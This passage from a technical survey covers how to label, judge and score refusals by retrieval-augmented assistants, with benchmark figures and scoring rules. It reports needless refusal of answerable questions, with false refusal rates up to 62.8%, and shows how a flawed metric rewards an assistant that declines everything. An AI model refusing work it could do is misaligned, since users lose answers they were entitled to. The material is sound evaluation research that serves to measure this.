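In the *Minecraft* study, the disputes centred on replies that began with an abstention and then denied that the item existed. Nine of the 70 replies did this, and at least two of the three students labelled seven of the nine as denials. The same kind of reply caused most of the disagreements when two other model judges relabelled about 1,000 replies. The students' average pairwise kappa was 0.57. Merging abstentions and denials into one label raised it only to 0.67, so the students also disagreed about which replies were answers.

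Kirichenko and colleagues had a label for partial abstention and discussed every reply on which the three raters disagreed. Discussion is slow, but it makes raters state the rule they are using. Their model judge answers only "yes" or "no", so its 88% does not show whether it could recognise a partial abstention. The judge also receives a label indicating whether the question calls for abstention, which could influence how it classifies a borderline reply.

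Three judges had almost the same accuracy but made different errors. Llama 3.1 8B found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. GPT-4o found only 77%, but 96% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. An evaluator who used GPT-4o would therefore report a lower abstention rate than one who used Llama 3.1 8B on the same replies.

In 10 of the 16 disagreements in Xie and colleagues' study, the judge labelled the reply an abstention and the human rater did not. Xie and colleagues call this a conservative bias and consider it acceptable because it does not systematically favour any model. But counting too many abstentions makes an assistant look better on unanswerable questions, so the bias is not conservative there. All 100 replies came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, so the check can't show whether other models would benefit equally. A split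 of 10 to 6 could also easily arise by chance, and with only one human rater, nobody can tell how many of the 16 disagreements were that rater's mistakes.

The study's grading instructions accept a correct answer to an answerable question even if the model adds that it is unsure. On unanswerable questions, expressing uncertainty can count as abstaining. An assistant that said it was unsure in every reply might therefore gain credit on both kinds of question.

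Classifiers can also miss plain refusals because of how they are worded. Hildebrand and colleagues built a classifier that compares each reply with a small set of labelled examples and copies the label of the closest match. A reviewer who checked 48 results found that it had twice failed to recognise wording such as "the provided excerpt does not contain" as an abstention. Their test counts any reply classified as a statement as a hallucination unless it is completely correct, so it counted these refusals as hallucinations. The researchers have since expanded the set of examples. Evaluators who use such a classifier should check a sample of the supposed hallucinations for missed refusals.

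### A labelling guide

Raters should judge whether the assistant declined, not whether it should have. One reviewer in the study by Khoeurn and colleagues confused the two and had to re-rate the replies to all ten unanswerable questions. To prevent this, the evaluator can hide whether a question is answerable until the rater has chosen a label.

Raters should read the whole reply and then take the first label that fits:

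1. The reply rejects something the question assumes and presents this as fact: **premise denial**.
2. It admits that information is missing but supplies that information anyway, even as a guess: **refusal followed by an answer**.
3. It answers one part of the question and says that it can't answer another: **partial answer with a stated gap**.
4. It asks which of several meanings the user intends and does not settle on one: **question back**.
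5. It says that the information is missing and gives no answer: **full abstention**.
6. It declines for another reason or gives no reason: **other refusal**.
7. Anything else is an **answer**, or a **hedged answer** if it expresses doubt.

The next table applies these rules to mixed cases, most of them adapted from the worked examples that Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro gave their judge. The user has asked when the evening tour starts, unless the table gives another question.

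| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I could not find this. I would need to know whether there is an evening tour." | Full abstention | Doubting that the tour exists is not the same as denying it |
| "I could not find this, as the museum has no evening tour." | Premise denial | The denial takes priority over the refusal |
| "I could not find this. The morning tour starts at 10:00." | Full abstention, with nearby information | The reply does not offer 10:00 as the answer |
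| "I could not find this. Other museums start theirs at 18:00, so this one probably does too." | Refusal followed by an answer | The user receives a guess |
| "The morning tour starts at 10:00." | Answer | The reply answers a different question and never declines |
| "It is closed on Mondays", after "When does the museum open on Mondays?" | Premise denial | The question assumes that the museum opens on Mondays |
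| "It is closed on Mondays", after "Does the museum open on Mondays?" | Answer | The question makes no such assumption |

Two of these decisions depart from published rules. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro limit premise denial to claims that the thing itself does not exist, so they would label both replies about Mondays as answers. Khoeurn and colleagues would probably label the reply about the morning tour as a hedge, because a nearby fact can mislead a reader who overlooks the difference. A separate tick-box for nearby information lets the evaluator calculate the abstention rate with or without such replies. Publishing the number of replies under each label lets readers calculate the rate with or without premise denials.

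## Deciding whether it should have declined

After raters label a reply as a refusal, the evaluator has to decide whether the model should have refused. That depends on where the answer was supposed to come from. If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, it may be elsewhere in the document collection, in the model's training data, or only in sources outside both.

### One refusal, four verdicts

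In a variation of the earlier example, the user asks, "And on Mondays?" and the search returns only the year-old page, which does not mention Mondays. The collection also contains a leaflet with the Monday hours, but the search misses it. The model's training data included a guidebook that correctly listed the museum as closed on Mondays. The assistant replies, "I could not find this."

| Source | Does it answer the question? | Was the refusal right? |
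|---|---|---|
| Retrieved context | No | Yes |
| Whole collection | Yes, in the leaflet | No, the search should have found it |
| The model's own knowledge | Yes, from the guidebook | No, if the model may use what it learned in training |
| The world | Yes, the museum's staff know | No |

The retrieved context is the fairest source for comparing language models, as it is when rating support. The collection is better for judging a whole product, because the product should be able to answer a question that its documents answer. Judging only by whether an answer exists anywhere in the world is too harsh, because almost every factual question has one and the assistant would hardly ever be right to decline.

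The model's own knowledge is awkward to use because the evaluator must first find out what the model knows. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, asked models each question several times without any passages, and counted it as known if enough of the replies were correct. They also checked whether any of three retrieved Wikipedia passages contained the answer. For one set of 11,108 trivia questions and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, their counts imply these totals:

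| Where the answer must be | Questions the model should decline |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages | 4,630 (42%) |
| The model's own knowledge | 5,461 (49%) |
| Either of the two | 2,652 (24%) |

Sun and colleagues use the last rule, which gives each model its own answer key. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, 32% of the questions had no answer in either place, so that model should decline more often.

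The choice of source can also decide whether a change to an assistant looks like an improvement. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave models a search tool over 21 million Wikipedia passages and hid every passage that could answer the question. If the collection determines which questions are answerable, the models should have declined all 557. The table shows what Claude Opus 5.5 did, with and without an instruction to answer "unknown" unless the search results contained evidence. The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended without a usable answer.

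| Questions | Instruction | Declined | Correct from memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 257 real search queries | No | 0.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| 257 real search queries | Yes | 21.4% | 22.2% | 50.6% |
| 300 questions that combine facts | No | 2.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| 300 questions that combine facts | Yes | 20.0% | 29.0% | 44.0% |

Judged against the document collection, the instruction clearly succeeded. But on the search queries, correct answers fell by 19 percentage points and wrong ones by only 2, so most of the answers users lost were correct. A law firm might accept that, because nobody can check an answer the model gives from memory against the firm's documents. The automatic scoring also counted some correct answers as wrong, so the error rates are upper limits.

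A question can be answerable from the collection but not from the retrieved context, even if nobody deliberately withholds a passage. In the *Minecraft* test described earlier, the search returned the intended passage for 91.0% of the 700 answerable questions. For the other 63, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro would count a refusal as a failure, although the model may have had nothing to base an answer on. Because applications have different standards for an acceptable reply, *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) lets users set their own criteria.

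### Sufficient context

To judge a refusal by the retrieved context, someone has to decide whether that context answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer does not have to be true, and the rater does not need to know the right one. The museum's old page is therefore sufficient for the Sunday question, even though its answer, "10:00", is now wrong.

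A passage can be relevant and still lack the information needed to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what the error means and what causes it is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention the answer, CERN.

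Raters may combine facts from several passages but may not supply a missing one. If the context gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother, it does not settle where Bob was born. A context that allows several answers is sufficient only if it also contains enough to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about taking the train to Marseille does. An old page that gives 10:00 and a notice that gives 11:00 are insufficient together unless something shows which is current.

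Human experts applied this definition to 115 pairs of questions and contexts, without using the reference answers or any model's reply. The researchers had made the set difficult by adding passages that were closely related to the question but did not answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 107 of the 115 human labels (93.0%). Labeling a context sufficient whenever it contained the reference answer matched 80.9% of the human labels and missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts.

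The next table shows how four models behaved on the 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient contexts, according to the human labels.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
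| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The four models, all from 2024, declined far more often when the context was insufficient, but still answered between 38% and 50% of those questions, usually wrongly. With 52 contexts, the refusal rates have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so they are too imprecise to rank the models.

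Newer small models have the same problem. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

Retrieval may itself make a model more likely to answer when it should decline. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the first figure seems to cover all the questions in a dataset and the second only those for which the search failed. Those questions are probably harder, so the passages may not account for all of the increase.

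An assistant can be right to answer even when the context is insufficient. On three larger datasets labelled by Gemini, Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact and the model supplied the other from its training. Joren and colleagues consider answering ideal when the context and the model's knowledge are enough together. An evaluator who wants to count such answers as failures should first tell the assistant to use only the passages.

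Chen and colleagues argue that whether the passages are sufficient depends on the question and the passages, not on the model that reads them. One label therefore serves for every model that receives the same passages. But an evaluator who makes contexts insufficient by removing evidence can leave clues that reveal the label, such as an empty list. In one dataset, counting the passages identified the sufficient set 89.1% of the time. In another, the researchers had replaced a needed passage with a distractor, which usually shared fewer words with the question. A score based on this word overlap was right 94.1% of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets reduced this to 51.0%, or almost chance, but a program that saw only the passages, without the question, was still right 74.3% of the time.

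### When the list of gold passages is incomplete

Labelling each context by hand is slow because each search program returns different passages for every turn. Evaluators can instead use the list of gold passages that test builders already have. If the context contains no gold passage, the evaluator calls it insufficient and counts any refusal as correct.

The shortcut works only if the list is complete. Bondarenko and colleagues warn that annotators' search tools miss evidence, especially when it is scattered, as it is for a broad question such as "How to open a small business?" In the SemEval competition built on *MTRAG*, 27 systems retrieved relevant passages for one question that the annotators had labelled unanswerable.

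Removing the gold passages doesn't reliably remove the answer either. Chandradevan and colleagues took 748 of the real search queries and deleted the articles that were supposed to answer them. For 491 queries, about two-thirds, the answer's wording still appeared in the next 50 results. Some of those passages may have contained the words without answering the question, but the researchers sensibly dropped all 491 queries.

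In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) measured how often the shortcut fails. They used *RECOR*, a test set of 211 conversations, with 858 turns in total, based mainly on questions from online forums. Each turn has gold documents and a reference answer. The document collections also contain "hard negatives", documents chosen because they look relevant to a question but supposedly do not answer it.

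The researchers ran four search methods of increasing quality and kept the top five documents for each turn. They labelled each set of five in two ways. The shortcut was to check whether the set included a gold document. For the content label, they gave Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the conversation, the reference answer and the five documents. They used it to classify whether the documents supported the core of that answer as "yes", "partial" or "no".

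| Search method | Ranking quality (0 to 1) | No gold document | Answer missing | Held the answer, among contexts without gold | Precision of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the current question | 0.18 | 71.6% | 45.0% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Keywords from the whole conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 18.3% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Keywords from three model-written versions of the question | 0.55 | 23% | 7.9% | 68% | 0.18 |
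| The same, plus a search by meaning | 0.59 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 72% | 0.10 |

Precision is the share of contexts without gold documents that actually lacked the answer, excluding partial cases. It fell at every step because better search programs find answers in documents nobody had marked as gold.

With the best search method, about 158 of the 858 contexts had no gold document, but only about 42 lacked the answer. The published rates imply that, of the 158, about 114 contained the whole answer, 31 contained part of it and 13 contained none. Assuming that the system should have declined whenever the gold document was missing was therefore clearly right for about 13 contexts and clearly wrong for about 114.

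The figures also imply the opposite error, in which the shortcut fails to flag contexts that lack the answer because they contain a gold document. If only 13 of the 42 contexts without the answer lacked a gold document, about 29 contained one. A turn can have several gold documents, and one may not be enough to answer it. Phi-4 may have misjudged some of the 29, though, because it also rejected 59 of the 858 contexts made up of the gold documents.

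Precision fell partly because few contexts lacked the answer, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. But the shortcut also became worse at distinguishing insufficient contexts from sufficient ones. The share of insufficient contexts it flagged, minus the share of sufficient contexts it flagged, fell from 0.52 to 0.15. If partial answers count as insufficient, precision still falls, from 0.72 to 0.28.

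### Checking the new labels

All this depends on whether Phi-4's labels are right. If Phi-4 accepted any document on the right subject, better search programs would appear to find more answers than they actually found. Kochergin and Konovalov tested the labels in several ways.

Some of the shortcut's mistakes can be found without a judge, because the context contains a near-copy of a gold document under a different identifier. Such copies appeared in 1.6% of the contexts without gold for the weakest search method, and in 16.4% and 9.5% for the two strongest. These cases are almost beyond dispute, but they account for only a small part of the problem.

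Qwen3-14B then labelled the contexts more strictly than Phi-4 had, but measured against its labels, the shortcut's precision also fell from 0.84 to 0.21. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 250 contexts without knowing which search method had produced them or what the shortcut had decided. Measured against the Opus labels, precision fell from 0.70 to 0.21. Two runs of Opus agreed on 97% of the contexts, which shows only that the model is consistent. Opus agreed at best moderately with the other two judges on individual contexts (a kappa of 0.38 with Phi-4 and 0.49 with Qwen3-14B), so the fall in precision is more certain than any single label.

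The researchers also paired each turn with documents retrieved for a different conversation on the same broad subject, which should almost never contain the answer. Phi-4 accepted 4.1% of these contexts, and Qwen3-14B accepted none. Four smaller models accepted between 7% and 31%, which makes them unsuitable for estimating rates. The test rules out a judge that accepts everything, but a judge could pass it and still accept too many documents that discuss the question without answering it.

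Finally, a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to answer from the contexts. It was correct for 62–67% of the contexts that lacked gold but held the answer according to Phi-4, and for 23–30% of those where Phi-4 had found no answer. With no documents, it was correct for 1%, but it had been told to abstain in that case and nearly always did, so the 1% does not show that it lacked the knowledge. The gap between the first two results is better evidence that Phi-4's labels are informative. The researchers did not run this test on the strongest search method.

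The human judgments come from *MTRAG*, whose annotators marked passages as relevant or irrelevant while writing the conversations. Kochergin and Konovalov ran five search methods on 777 of its turns. The shortcut's precision fell from 0.72 with the weakest method to 0.50 with the strongest, so the problem does not depend on the hard negatives in *RECOR*. Phi-4 accepted only 8% of the passages that annotators had rejected when it saw them one at a time. With the strongest method, it found the answer in 109 contexts without a gold passage, and only one of these relied solely on rejected passages.

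This is reassuring about the judge, but it is not human confirmation of the 109 labels. In 56 of those cases, the answer came only from passages that no annotator had seen for that turn. The *RECOR* labels come entirely from models, and every judge saw the reference answer, which may have made them all more likely to find it in the documents. The exact rates could therefore be fairly inaccurate. But precision fell under all six judges and in the audit, and even at the audit's 0.21, the shortcut would be wrong about roughly four in five of the contexts it flags.

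### How the shortcut rewards needless refusal

In one *RECOR* conversation, a user asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returns a document explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the search does not return it, so the shortcut labels the context insufficient. An assistant therefore gets the mark only if it declines, even though it could answer correctly from the returned document.

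Suppose two assistants each receive the strongest search method's 158 contexts without gold. The first declines every question, while the second answers the 114 whose answer is in the context and declines the other 44.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions according to the shortcut | 158 of 158 | 44 of 158 |
| Needless refusals according to the content labels | 114 | 0 |

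A developer who trusted the shortcut would choose the first assistant. The shortcut also makes comparisons between search programs less reliable, because the better program produces more of these mislabelled contexts.

Kochergin and Konovalov found that the shortcut also makes the worse method of predicting when to decline look better. With the second search method and the shortcut's labels, the search program's top score seemed to detect insufficient contexts better than Qwen3-4B did, although that score is computed without reading the documents. With the content labels, Qwen3-4B did better. The search score predicts whether the program found a gold document, which is all that the shortcut records. Of 258 comparisons that a study might report, 75 changed direction or statistical significance when the researchers replaced the shortcut with Phi-4's labels. Replacing Phi-4 with Qwen3-14B changed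 only 25, and none reversed direction.

### A procedure

The following procedure judges refusals by the retrieved context and draws on the recommendations in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*.

1. **Choose the source and tell the assistant.** Decide whether it may use knowledge from training, and put the rule in its instructions.
2. **Save the context for every turn and every system.** Two assistants with different search programs need separate labels, even for the same question.
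3. **Label each context by its content.** Record whether it holds the whole answer, part of it or none, and quote the words that supply it. Do this without looking at the assistant's reply.
4. **Use at least two model judges from different developers if there are too many contexts for people.** First give them contexts from other conversations, and reject any judge that often finds answers there.
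5. **Have people check a random sample for each search program.** They should not see the judges' labels, and the sample should include contexts both with and without gold passages. With 50 contexts per program, a rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a close comparison needs more.
6. **Compare the context label with the label for the reply.**

| Context | The assistant declined | The assistant answered |
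|---|---|---|
| Holds the whole answer | Needless refusal | Check support and truth |
| Holds part of the answer | Needless for that part | Best if it gives that part and states the gap |
| Holds no answer | Right | Should have declined, unless it may use its own knowledge |

Raters in step 3 should carefully check documents that the test builders rejected or never considered. With the third search method in *RECOR*, 41% of the answers that the shortcut missed were in hard negatives for the same question, 19% in gold documents for other turns, 14% in near-copies of gold documents and 13% in neighbouring parts of a gold page.

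An evaluator judging a whole product should also search the collection whenever the assistant declined and the context held no answer. If the leaflet with the Monday hours turns up, the language model was right to decline, but the product failed the user by not retrieving the leaflet.

The published result should name the source and the search program. For the museum, it might read: "We judged refusals by the five passages retrieved for each turn. Two people checked 100 of the 600 context labels. We told the assistant not to use outside knowledge." Readers can then see that a correct refusal to answer "And on Mondays?" means only that those five passages did not contain the hours.

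## Turning ratings into a score

Suppose two assistants get the same 100 questions, and raters label each reply as right, wrong or declined. Assistant A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines 5. Assistant B gets 45 right and 10 wrong, and declines 45. A gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, so which assistant scores higher depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each label.

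### Five rates to report

Suppose also that 70 of the questions have an answer in the retrieved passages and 30 do not. The replies divide as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 70 answerable questions | 60 | 8 | 2 |
| A, 30 unanswerable questions | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| B, 70 answerable questions | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| B, 30 unanswerable questions | 0 | 5 | 25 |

These counts give five rates:

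| Rate | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 95% | 55% |
| Accuracy over all questions | Right answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | Right answers ÷ questions answered | 63% | 82% |
| False refusal rate | Answerable questions declined ÷ answerable questions | 3% | 29% |
| Missed refusal rate | Unanswerable questions answered ÷ unanswerable questions | 90% | 17% |

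Any one rate can mislead if it is published alone. An assistant that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would have perfect accuracy over attempted questions, and only its coverage of 1% would show how rarely it answered. An assistant that declined everything would have a missed refusal rate of zero. The evaluator also has to state whether "right" means supported, true or both, and which of the labels for partial and hedged replies count as declining.

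Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, measured the last two rates for leading models of the time. They started with 100 questions that those models answered correctly from a supplied passage. Language models then introduced flaws, for example by giving two different figures for a company's revenue or deleting the name of its chief executive. A minor flaw left the question answerable, so the model should still have answered. After a more serious one, it should have refused and named the type of flaw. This produced 1,600 test items with these results:

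| Model | False refusal rate | Missed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | About 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Models that rarely answered questions they should have refused tended to refuse more of the questions they should have answered. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.78. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable questions, but that rate does not apply to ordinary questions, because every answerable question in the test had a minor flaw.

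The main finding is that, on a second set of 1,506 items with ten passages each, no model refused correctly on even half of the unanswerable items. The best, DeepSeek-R1, managed 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 73.0% on the first set to 36.1%. These figures overstate the problem, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model named the right flaw. On the first set, GPT-4o detected most of the flawed items but named the right flaw in only 54.1% of its correct refusals. A refusal for the wrong reason is still better for the user than a false answer, so the missed refusal rate is the better measure of harm. It reached 53.7% for Amazon's Nova Premier on the second set.

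### Two scoring rules

To rank assistants, an evaluator has to combine the rates, which means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, a test of 4,409 questions built largely at Meta, used this rule:

| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Correct, with no hallucinated content | 1 |
| Acceptable | Useful, with minor errors that do no harm | 0.5 |
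| Missing | A refusal, a request for clarification or a system error | 0 |
| Incorrect | Wrong or irrelevant | −1 |

If all the right answers are rated perfect, A scores (60 − 35) ÷ 100, or 0.25, and B scores (45 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.35. B ranks higher even though A leads by 15 points on accuracy. The rule gives a sensible clarifying question the same score as a crash, so it is poorly suited to conversations with underspecified questions.

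Although dated, results from 2024 show that the penalty for wrong answers can reveal a decline that accuracy alone would miss. Yang and colleagues scored GPT-4 Turbo automatically, merging "perfect" and "acceptable". When they gave it up to five web pages per question, its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 35.9%, but its wrong answers rose from 13.5% to 28.2%, so its score fell from 20.0 to 7.7 out of 100. The pages led it to answer about 17 more questions in every hundred, and wrong answers accounted for nearly all of the increase.

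Katsis and colleagues scored *MTRAG* differently. They first had a model judge decide whether each reply declined, which it did with over 97% accuracy, and then applied this rule:

| | The reply answers, fully or partly | The reply declines |
|---|---|---|
| The passages contain at least part of the answer | Quality score from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| The passages do not contain the answer | 0 | 1 |

The quality score comes from automatic measures that compare the reply with the reference answer, the passages or both. These measures were not designed for refusals. Even a correct refusal may not match the wording of the passages, so the rule replaces the measures' scores for refusals. Rosenthal and colleagues kept the rule for *MTRAG-UN* and added a separate measure for underspecified questions.

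If every right answer has a quality of 1 and every wrong answer 0, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.70. B again scores higher, this time because it earns 25 points for correct refusals, which the first rule does not reward.

The two rules also disagree about faithful but wrong answers. Here are the museum replies again, supposing the museum does close on Mondays, though this isn't on its old page.

| Question | Reply | Rule with a penalty | Rule based on the passages |
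|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday hours | "10:00" | −1 | High |
| Sunday hours | "11:00" | 1 | Low |
| Sunday hours | "9:30" | −1 | Low |
| Sunday hours | "I could not find this" | 0 | 0 |
| Monday hours | "Closed on Mondays" | 1 | 0 |
| Monday hours | "I could not find this" | 0 | 1 |

The penalty rule scores replies by whether they are true, so the wrong answers "10:00" and "9:30" lose the same amount. The other rule gives credit for "10:00" because it matches the page. Neither total can replace the separate labels for support and truth.

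Katsis and colleagues also report how often each model correctly chose whether to answer or decline. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on a subset of 426 tasks. But that subset should include all 55 unanswerable tasks in *MTRAG*, and if it does, an assistant that never declined would have scored 0.87. Reporting false and missed refusal rates separately would have made the problem clear, because that assistant's missed refusal rate would be 100%.

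The proportion of unanswerable questions can reverse a ranking. If A and B kept behaving as they did on each type of question, A would overtake B under the penalty rule once fewer than about 19% of the questions were unanswerable. At *MTRAG*'s share of about 7%, A would score 0.63 and B 0.52. An evaluator should therefore use a share close to the one real users produce, or publish the score for each type of question.

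### When guessing pays

The size of the penalty matters just as much. Let $L$ be the number of points lost for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining. A and B tie when

$$60 - 35L = 45 - 10L \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = 0.6$$

A wins if a wrong answer costs less than 0.6 points, and B wins if it costs more.

The same penalty determines when an assistant should answer. If its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, it can expect to gain $p$ points and lose $L(1-p)$. Answering beats declining when

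$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 4 raises the required chance of being right to 80%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A penalty of 0.6 lowers it to 37.5%. A and B tie at that penalty because A answered 40 more questions than B, with 15 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones, so 37.5% of its extra answers were right.

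With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason hallucination persists. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so declining is never a model's best choice, however low its confidence. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

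The argument also applies to assistants with retrieval, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining to answer when the search finds nothing. It applies to the answerable questions in *MTRAG* too, where declining scores 0 and a wrong answer cannot score lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be to answer. For a confidence target $t$, a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Without a stated target, they argue, no model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right, because the penalty determines how often a model should abstain.

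The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that the incentive exists. Determining how much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive requires empirical evidence, which a survey of scoring rules can't provide. There is some evidence that training affects refusal. Muhamed and colleagues compared two training methods on the same family of open models, and for the 7-billion-parameter version, one method produced 3.4 times as many correct refusals as the other.

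A more practical objection is that a fixed penalty treats all errors alike, even though a wrong dose of medicine can kill and a wrong opening time wastes an hour. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. They also acknowledge that penalties based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because harm varies with the application and the user. Scoring each claim instead of each reply makes the penalty depend on the number of errors, but an assistant could then offset a serious error by adding safe, trivial claims.

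The penalty also works only if raters notice the errors. Suppose they mistake half of the wrong answers for right ones. Under a penalty of 1, a wrong answer then gains 1 point half the time and loses 1 point the other half, for an average of zero. Declining also scores zero, so a system loses nothing on average by guessing. The evaluator would need a penalty of 3 to restore the intended threshold of 50%. This concern is realistic because crowd workers missed far more than half of the factual errors in the confident replies that Hosking and colleagues tested.

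In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied a penalty of 4 when scoring three commercial products, including one from their employer, CustomGPT.ai. Each product answered 1,000 short factual questions three times, using the same 1,000 documents. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and the researchers counted any answer to those as wrong, even if it was true.

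| Product | Right | Declined | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |

Google's product led on accuracy, and OpenAI's led on the penalised score at every penalty from 1 to 9. But the ranking also depends on how the 18 questions are scored. Google's product answered them in 53 of 54 attempts and was right 33 times, presumably from its training. The published rates imply that if those 33 answers had counted as right, along with the few that OpenAI's product got right, Google's would have led by about 0.94 to 0.93 at a penalty of 1.

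Do Rosario and colleagues did not state the penalty to the products, although Kalai and colleagues advise doing so. Stating the penalty makes comparisons between models fairer, because each model can adjust its caution to the rule. But customers never state a penalty, so a test of a finished product should measure its default caution. In either case, the evaluator can publish scores for several penalties and let readers choose the one that fits their use.

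### Replies that admit a gap

Automatic scores can penalise an assistant for admitting that it lacks information, even when people prefer that it does. *Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems wrote articles from a supplied set of videos. Each article had to meet a detailed request from an imagined reader, such as a statistician who wants the vote shares in Canada's 2025 election. Some requests were for information that the videos might not contain. Three people judged the articles for 19 requests, and a program called MiRAGE scored them. In the table, precision roughly measures how much of an article's information is correct, and recall how much of the expected information the article includes.

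| System | Human score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARQUIS, repeated question answering | 3.83 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| TRACE-04 | 3.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| MARQUIS-Ginger | 3.12 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Organisers' baseline | 3.09 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| MARQUIS, single round of question answering | 3.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The system that people liked best had less than half the baseline's precision. The preferred system splits each request into smaller questions and declines those that the videos can't answer. Martin and colleagues conclude that the judges rewarded it for declining and that MiRAGE counted those refusals as failures.

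That is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the preference came from the admissions. The single-round version also answers smaller questions and has nearly the same automatic scores, yet people rated it no higher than the baseline. Martin and colleagues mention that judges found the question-and-answer layout easier to follow and that repeated rounds made better articles, and both may have helped. A stronger test would be to show judges the same article with and without its admissions. The competition is still a good reason to check how an automatic score handles a refusal before using it.

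The rule for *MTRAG* has the opposite bias, because it rewards only explicit refusals. An assistant that answers an unanswerable question by reporting only what the passages contain scores 0 if it doesn't say that the answer is missing. This seems to have lowered the score of the University of Amsterdam's entry to the SemEval competition. According to *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, when the system used its own search results, its faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.66 after the organisers applied the rule, and its overall score fell from 0.56 to 0.49. It came 20th of 29. The official score also left out underspecified questions, so the rule may not fully explain these drops.

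A reply that admits the gap can still score 0 if it adds a related fact, because the judge may treat it as a partial answer. For example, "The page does not give Monday hours, but the museum opens at 10:00 on Sundays" could score the same as an invented Monday time. That seems too harsh when the reply clearly distinguishes the added fact from the missing one, but Khoeurn and colleagues warn that another year's figure may mislead a policy reader as badly as a confident wrong answer.

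A scale with more levels can give such mixed replies a score of their own. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which tests reasoning problems that lack a necessary premise, uses these scores:

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers as if nothing were missing | 0 |
| States an assumption and answers | 25 |
| Abstains | 50 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the missing fact | 75 |
| Asks for the missing premise | 100 |

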